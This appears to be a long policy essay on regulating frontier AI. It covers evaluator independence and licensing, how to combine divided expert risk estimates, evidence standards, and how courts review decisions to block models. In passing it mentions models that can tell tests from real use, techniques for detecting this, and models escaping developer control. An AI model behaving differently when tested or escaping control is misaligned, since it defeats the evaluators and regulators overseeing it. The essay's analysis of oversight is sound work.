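Evidence from other industries supports Bullock's prediction. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emission limits, and drivers choose the garage. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied about 28 million of these tests for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) and found that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. In 2011, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found something similar for credit ratings. As the agency Fitch took business from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults.

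But the New York garages all had state licences, and the large rating agencies had official recognition. From 1975, American financial rules gave special weight to ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised. The commission recognised few new agencies, and mergers left only three by the early 2000s. All three gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed a few years later. Recognition had kept competitors out but had not made the agencies strict, because the companies that issued the securities still chose and paid them.

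Suppose an evaluator expects $5 million in future profit from one developer, and a damning report would raise its chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Reporting bad results honestly would then cost the evaluator $2 million on average. Suppose also that the regulator back-checks a fifth of all evaluations and detects four out of five false reports among those it checks. A dishonest evaluator has a 16 per cent chance of exposure, so dishonesty pays unless exposure would cost it more than $12.5 million. Losing its licence would cost more than that if it had three such clients, but not if it had only one. If the regulator assigned the work at a fixed fee, honesty would cost the evaluator nothing, and a small penalty would be enough to deter false reports.

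The threat to revoke a licence also has to be believable. If only two organisations hold licences, revoking one will leave the other with more work than it can do. American prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when they decided not to indict the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared it would collapse and leave only three large firms.

There are also good arguments against licensing. New evaluators may have the best methods but no money for lawyers and applications, and a plan that the government approved last year may not suit this year's models. The *Washington Examiner*'s "The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill" reported industry objections to an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded FRONTIER. FRONTIER would let licensed evaluators subcontract work to specialists, which would give newcomers a way in, although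 the specialists would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and qualifications. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would also report every year on how many evaluators have licences and what keeps others out.

The more serious danger is political, because a minister who can replace a vaccine committee could also license only the evaluators who suit the government, or revoke a licence by claiming that an evaluator's methods were "obsolete". Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since it has had conflicts with the administration. Rather than remove all standards, which would be extreme, Congress could require published reasons for every refusal and a quick appeal to a court. This would make abuse harder without letting evaluators certify themselves.

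On balance, licences are worth having as a minimum standard of competence, but they don't remove the need to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. None of these bills clearly does that. Congress considered doing it for credit rating agencies in 2010, when the Senate voted for Al Franken's amendment to have a board assign agencies to rate new securities. The final law required only a study, and the commission never adopted the idea.

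### The evaluators that exist

A law licensing outside evaluators would have very few candidates at first. The best known is METR. It relies on donations, which protects it from the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. But its access to models comes with conditions. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, but readers couldn't tell whether the review had changed the report.

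METR would also have to show that it stays independent of donors who mostly worry about catastrophic risks, and of the developers where some of its staff, such as Benton, used to work.

Irregular, by contrast, is a security company that several leading developers pay to test their models. It also raised $80 million from investors in 2025. It can therefore afford more engineers, but it is hard for it to claim "independence from the AI industry" when its customers are AI developers. If the Under Secretary interpreted that phrase strictly, the most experienced evaluators might not qualify. Allowing developers' regular contractors to qualify would leave the phrase with very little meaning.

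The EU's Code of Practice already calls for signatories to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. A developer is also exempt if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. This is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers no reason to want more of them. FRONTIER has a similar gap, because its licensed assessments become compulsory a year after the first licence goes to an evaluator with room for a client. If no evaluator qualifies, the requirement never takes effect.

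The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising an earlier blueprint for federal rules, objected that third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations relied on methods "that do not yet exist". That objection is too strong for tests of particular abilities, which government institutes and METR run regularly. It is fair for the broader judgement FRONTIER calls for, of whether a company's whole approach to catastrophic risk is adequate. A legislature could start by requiring outside tests of a few abilities that evaluators know how to measure, and add the broader assessment once someone has shown how to do it.

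### The employees' letter under this design

Suppose FRONTIER is in force, the developer in the running example is large enough to need a licensed evaluator, and the two employees send the evaluator their letter. The evaluator can demand all 40 test records and interview the testers. It can then give the model the missing tools and rerun the tests.

Whether the evaluator would take the letter seriously depends on which evaluator the developer hired. If five evaluators have licences and only four routinely use those tools, a developer that knows its model would fail their tests can hire the fifth, which will truthfully report that the model passed all its own tests. If the regulator chose the evaluator at random, the developer would have only a one-in-five chance of getting that one. The Under Secretary could also order a second assessment by one of the other four, but someone would first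 have to suspect a problem, so the employees could improve their chances by sending the Under Secretary the same letter.

If the evaluator gets a workable attack plan out of the model and the safeguards fail, the government learns of it on the same day as the developer. An ordinary deficiency starts the exchange of letters, which takes three weeks. A report of an imminent catastrophic risk goes to the Secretary within 72 hours, who could suspend the model while the developer repaired the safeguards. This is much faster than the three months the AI Office might need to do everything itself, mainly because the evaluator already has access and knows the company's systems.

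If the evaluator finds nothing, the regulator should ask what the evaluator did before the regulator accepts the result. The evaluator can answer the employees' objection by describing the tools it used, the hours it spent and the attempts that failed. If it reports only that the developer followed industry practice, the tests that were missing when the letter was written are still missing.

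## Acting when experts disagree

Suppose an evaluator repeats the tests in the running example with the missing tools, and the model writes an attack plan. Specialists disagree about whether the plan would work. The regulator asks ten experts how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe that a delay would prevent. Eight say 0.5 per cent and two say 10 per cent.

A rule to follow the consensus gives no answer here, because there is no general agreement to follow. The jury theorem doesn't help either, since it applies to yes-or-no questions and none of the ten thinks the risk is zero. What happens to the model then depends on the standard of proof and on who has to meet it:

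- If the regulator must prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not, it loses. It would lose even if all ten experts said 10 per cent.
- If it must prove that the risk is probably above 2 per cent, it most likely loses, because eight of the ten put the risk lower.
- If the developer must prove that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, the developer loses, and would lose even if all ten said 0.5 per cent.

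If a legislature writes "act on the best science" into a law without choosing among these standards, it leaves the most important decision to whoever applies the law.

### The threshold rule

Decision theory offers a simple standard. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the regulator does nothing, *H* the size of the harm that action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if *pH* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. American law has a version of this standard from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the loss.

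Suppose delaying the model would cost $1 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to users, and could prevent a harm of $50 billion. The delay is then worth its cost if the probability of harm is above a threshold of 1/50, or 2 per cent. It would prevent an average of $250 million in harm if the eight experts are right, which is less than it costs, and $5 billion if the two are right, which is five times its cost.

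The threshold depends on figures that people can also dispute. If a delay had only an even chance of preventing the harm, *H* would be $25 billion and the threshold 4 per cent. The rule also treats a 2 per cent chance of losing $50 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay more than $1 billion to avoid that risk if the society might not recover from the disaster, and a legislature that agreed with them would set a lower threshold.

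### Combining divided estimates

The regulator still needs a single value for *p*, and the usual ways of combining the ten answers lead to different decisions.

| Method | Combined estimate | Decision at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | Wait |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.9% | Wait |
| Average | 2.4% | Act |

The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%. At that average, a delay costs $1 billion and prevents $1.2 billion of harm on average.

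Averaging is right if one of the two groups understands the danger correctly, the regulator can't tell which, and the minority has a 20 per cent chance of being right. The laws of probability then require the regulator to weight each group's estimate by that chance. This fits a dispute between two theories, for example about whether a novice could carry out the plan without laboratory training. The median makes more sense if all ten experts are measuring the same thing and a very high answer is probably a mistake. If the two experts have seen evidence that the others haven't, the regulator should show it to the others and ask again before combining the estimates.

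A group's share of the experts may differ from its chance of being right. If the minority's chance is *w*, the average is 0.5% + 9.5% × *w*, which exceeds 2 per cent when *w* is above about 16 per cent. So the regulator only has to decide whether the two experts in the minority have at least a 16 per cent chance of being right. If they ran their own tests while the other eight read the developer's summary, they deserve much more weight than that. If they are repeating an argument that the others have already answered, they may deserve 5 per cent, which lowers the average to about 1 per cent.

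The main objection to averaging is that it rewards exaggeration. Suppose all ten experts believe the risk is 0.5 per cent, but one of them wants to stop the model's release and says 20 per cent. That one dishonest answer raises the average to 2.45 per cent, which is enough to delay the release. Experts who want the model released have far less room to exaggerate, because they can't go below zero. If the eight in the original example had all said zero, the average would still have been 2 per cent.

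The regulator could drop the highest and lowest answers before averaging. In the original example this gives 1.7 per cent, so the regulator would wait, but it would have discarded one of two honest warnings. The median resists exaggeration even better, but it would be 0.5 per cent whether the two experts said 10 or 90 per cent. That makes it a poor guide to catastrophic risk, where one well-informed person may see something the rest have missed.

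It is better to keep the average and make exaggeration harder. The regulator can choose its method before seeing any answers, and have each expert break the estimate into steps, such as the chance that someone tries the attack and the chance that the plan works, so that others can challenge an inflated step. It can also score experts on questions with checkable answers. A common scoring rule sets the penalty at the square of the error, so an expert who believes 0.5 per cent but says 20 per cent should expect a penalty almost nine times as large as for answering honestly. But someone who cares more about stopping a model than about a good score can still exaggerate.

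### How much evidence to demand

Legislators face a larger version of this problem in the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Some people worry more about acting too early, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of catastrophic risk from advanced AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. Martin Casado, of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed new kinds of regulation until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued more cautiously, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before it justifies "highly committal" policy.

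This last position follows from the threshold rule, since a policy that is expensive or hard to reverse has a high *C* and needs a higher *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to use. They are right that nobody can calibrate the estimates, but a regulator that lets the model go on sale without estimating *p* still acts as if *p* were below the threshold.

Casper and colleagues replied to the 2024 article the following February. They accepted that evidence is indispensable, but argued that a very high standard of evidence makes regulators systematically neglect some risks, because developers withhold some evidence and researchers study what is easy to measure. For example, testers can easily check whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group, and developers can train it not to, but the subtler biases that remain in its word choice are much harder to find.

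Evidence from experience is also weakest for dangers that have never happened. Casper and colleagues point out that the shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart. Nine successes rule out very little, because a shuttle with a 25 per cent chance of failing on each flight would still have a 7.5 per cent chance of surviving nine in a row (0.75⁹).

They also compare recent arguments against AI regulation with older ones from other industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The resemblance is a reason for a regulator to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't refute the argument. People can demand evidence insincerely and still be right that there isn't enough.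 There wasn't enough, for example, to support Wakefield's claim about the MMR vaccine.

*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that people can sometimes foresee a disaster that has never happened before. One of its examples is the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected although the volcano had been quiet for more than a century. The group's claim that the geologists had no statistics to go on is misleading, because they had dated the deposits of many earlier eruptions there. In the 1970s, they warned that the volcano might erupt again before the end of the century. AI has no comparable record, so the example mainly shows how useful indirect evidence can be when someone has collected it.

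In July 2025 Bommasani and the same co-authors, with three others, published a fuller version of their case. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used uncertainty to prevent regulation, and argued that policymakers shouldn't remain idle when evidence is limited, because policy can speed up the collection of evidence. Casper and colleagues had made a similar argument. The two sides now disagree mostly about how long to delay rules that restrict what developers may build or sell.

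### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because the rule will supply the missing knowledge.

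The threshold rule supports requiring developers to register their tests and hand over every result. Suppose this requirement costs $20 million and gives the regulator a 10 per cent chance of discovering the danger in time. If the danger is real, the requirement prevents a tenth of the $50 billion harm on average, so its threshold is $20 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.4 per cent. All ten experts put the risk above that, so their estimates all justify this cheaper requirement, even though they disagree about the delay.

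Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. Developers would register frontier models, report risk assessments done by themselves and by outsiders, describe how they protect a model from theft and how they would shut it down, and report serious incidents. The government would see the full documents, and the public would see an edited version. In lawsuits, courts could compare a developer's documents with its competitors', which would give each developer a reason to be at least as careful as the others.

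The requirement to document risks matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a dangerous design could help win a lawsuit against their employer. A company that investigates its own product honestly may therefore be worse off in court than one that never investigated. If every developer must document its risks, careful developers no longer face this disadvantage.

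In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. Several American states have since required safety frameworks and incident reports.

Critics object that such rules burden developers and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded legislators. The second answer is incomplete, because an agency that collects reports also gains staff and habits that favour more regulation. A more practical problem is that process rules tend to generate reports that somebody has to read, and these are useful only if something a developer might report would change what the regulator does.

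Bommasani and colleagues suggest a way to ensure this, which is to agree beforehand on what each result would lead to. Suppose the ten experts accept a test that detects nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in 20 harmless ones. Their estimates of the risk would change like this:

| Group | Before the test | If the test flags the model | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.05% |
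| Two experts | 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

The groups would still disagree about the risk but agree about the decision. If the test flags the model, both estimates are above 2 per cent, so everyone should favour a delay. If it doesn't, both are below 2 per cent, so everyone should favour a release.

This depends on how good the test is. If it detected only half of dangerous models, perhaps because many can distinguish tests from real use, the two experts' estimate after a clean result would still be 5.5 per cent, and the dispute would continue. The experts must also agree on the test's error rates. They are more likely to agree on these than on the chance of a catastrophe, because testers can measure error rates using models whose abilities they already know.

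### When a regulator departs from expert advice

A regulator that sides with two experts against eight can expect the developer to sue. The outcome then depends on how much of the science the judges are willing to decide for themselves.

The leading European case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Denmark banned this in January 1998, fearing that it would breed bacteria resistant to related drugs that hospitals needed. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned the practice throughout the EU anyway. Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, sued.

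The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the institutions don't have to wait until a danger is fully proven, but may not act on mere conjecture. They can reject a scientific committee's opinion if they explain why and their reasons are of a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this test by drawing on reports from other international and national bodies and on parts of the committee's own analysis. The judges added that scientific committees have scientific but not democratic legitimacy, so the institutions must decide how much risk to accept.

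By 2000, resistance to virginiamycin in one common kind of bacteria from Danish chickens had fallen by about half. It is much harder to show that any patients benefited, so the case doesn't show whether the committee or the Council judged the danger to people more accurately.

The EU's AI regulators will probably have to meet the same standard. If the AI Act's scientific panel found a model safe and the European Commission restricted it anyway, the Commission would need reasons as rigorous as the panel's. It could get them from an outside evaluator or from its own tests. Without either, it could not lawfully overrule the panel, even if it had good grounds to doubt the panel's finding.

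Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency must have looked at the relevant evidence and connected it rationally to its decision. In 2006 the EPA kept its yearly limit for fine soot at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its science advisers had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the limit back in 2009 because the agency hadn't adequately explained why 15 would protect the public. But in 2013 the same court upheld an ozone limit that was looser than the advisers wanted. The advisers hadn't made clear whether their figure came from science or from their own view of acceptable risk, and the court deferred to the agency on acceptable risk. Advisers are therefore harder to overrule when they separate their scientific findings from their views on acceptable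 risk.

Courts are most lenient when an agency predicts something that nobody can yet observe. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), environmental groups challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The commission had admitted the assumption was uncertain, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it, holding that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

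Forecasts of what attackers will be able to do with a frontier model fit that description well. However, the nuclear commission's assumption was reassuring, and it still can't be tested because the United States has no permanent store for its power stations' spent fuel. The same deference would protect an AI regulator whether it wrongly cleared a model or wrongly blocked one.

Judges still defer to agencies on facts, although many people expected *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to change this. In that case, the Supreme Court overturned its 1984 *Chevron* decision, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. But the Court noted that the 1946 act still requires them to defer to agencies' policy choices and findings of fact, and that Congress can still expressly leave a question to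 an agency. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Court again told judges to defer substantially to an agency's factual judgements.

Suppose a law lets an agency suspend a model that poses an "imminent" risk. A judge would now decide, without deferring to the agency, whether "imminent" covers an attack that would take someone six months to prepare. The judge should still defer to the agency on whether the model could help with that attack. Companies will therefore try to present scientific disputes as disputes about what the law's words mean, and a legislature can make this harder by defining those words.

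### How judges choose between consensus and their own assessment

Judges also face the choice between consensus and direct assessment when they decide which scientific evidence a court may hear. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted to use an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the evidence because the test had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Many American courts followed this rule for the next 70 years.

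The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and their experts relied partly on an unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies. Lower courts had excluded this evidence because the field didn't accept the method. The Supreme Court held that judges must examine the method themselves. They should still consider whether the field accepts it, but also whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often it gives wrong answers. When the lower court applied the new test, it excluded the families' evidence again.

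The *Frye* rule is easy to apply and keeps out most bad science, but it also keeps out good methods that are too new for the field to have accepted. The result depends heavily on which field the judge consults. American courts admitted bite-mark comparisons for decades because forensic dentists accepted them, until reviews by scientists outside that field found little evidence that they were reliable. An AI regulator that asked only developers' testing teams which tests were adequate could make the same mistake.

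*Daubert* gives a sound minority view a better chance of being admitted, but it requires judges to understand the science. Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried that it would turn them into "amateur scientists". In a survey of 400 state judges published in 2001, only about one in 20 could clearly explain what it means for a theory to be falsifiable or what an error rate is. Federal and state judges also went on admitting bite-mark evidence under the new rule.

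Courts in California, New York and Illinois, the three states with laws on frontier AI, still use a version of the "general acceptance" test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field before evidence based on it is admitted. If California's Attorney General sued a developer and relied on a new technique for detecting whether a model had recognised a test, the developer could try to have the evidence excluded because the field hadn't accepted the technique yet. In federal court, the government would have a better chance of getting the evidence admitted if it could show how often the technique is wrong.

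### Who would judge the science under the two federal drafts

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let the Commerce Department block a model only by petitioning a federal court. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc reported that the harm would also have to reach the thresholds in California's law. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

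According to Hashim, the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. *Loper Bright* ended deference on what laws mean. The draft would also end it on what a model can do, the kind of question on which judges are supposed to defer most under *Baltimore Gas*.

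A single district judge would therefore decide the scientific question, subject to appeal. Each side would probably bring experts, and the judge would apply *Daubert* to them. If those experts disagreed as sharply as the ten in the example, the judge would have to choose between them or combine their estimates, without training in how to do either. Federal judges can appoint neutral experts, but seldom do. In 1996, a judge handling lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four. They found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases in question, but took about two years to report. That could be too slow for a case about an AI model, which its developer may replace within months.

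The draft would also require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. In terms of the threshold rule, the judge would have to count *C* but wouldn't have to count *pH*. A sensible judge would consider both anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left out *pH* on purpose.

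Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the general approach. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, that courts already act quickly in emergencies over workplace safety and chemicals, and that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible. He thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

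According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 without any public explanation, and Anthropic responded by blocking all users' access to them. An official who can stop a model without giving evidence can also do so for political reasons. A judge can prevent that by requiring the government to show its evidence, without deciding the science from scratch.

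Senate negotiators were discussing something closer to Mowshowitz's order of events. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted national laboratory scientists to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons.

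*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

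| | Who judges the science first | What the court does | Who has to go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | The Commission, with its scientific panel | Checks that the reasons are scientifically adequate | The developer |
| Ordinary American regulation | The agency's staff | Checks the reasons and defers on technical predictions | The developer |
| Senate draft | Government experts, perhaps at national laboratories | Undecided | The developer |
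| Anthropic's draft | An evaluator the developer chooses, then the Commerce Department | Decides every question itself | The government |

If the Senate bill didn't specify how courts should review a decision to block a model, the ordinary rules would probably apply. Government scientists would then decide what the model can do, and a judge would check that they had considered the evidence, including dissenting experts' views. If the senators copied the words "without deference" from Anthropic's draft, the laboratories' findings would become one side's evidence in a trial.

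The last column of the table may matter as much as the others. Suppose a case takes six months and the developer plans to replace the model in five. Anthropic's draft would let the model stay on sale until it was replaced, unless the court issued an emergency order. The Senate's draft might keep the model from ever going on sale, even if the developer was right. Congress could limit both errors by letting the government suspend a model for a few weeks on published evidence and requiring a court to rule before the suspension ends.
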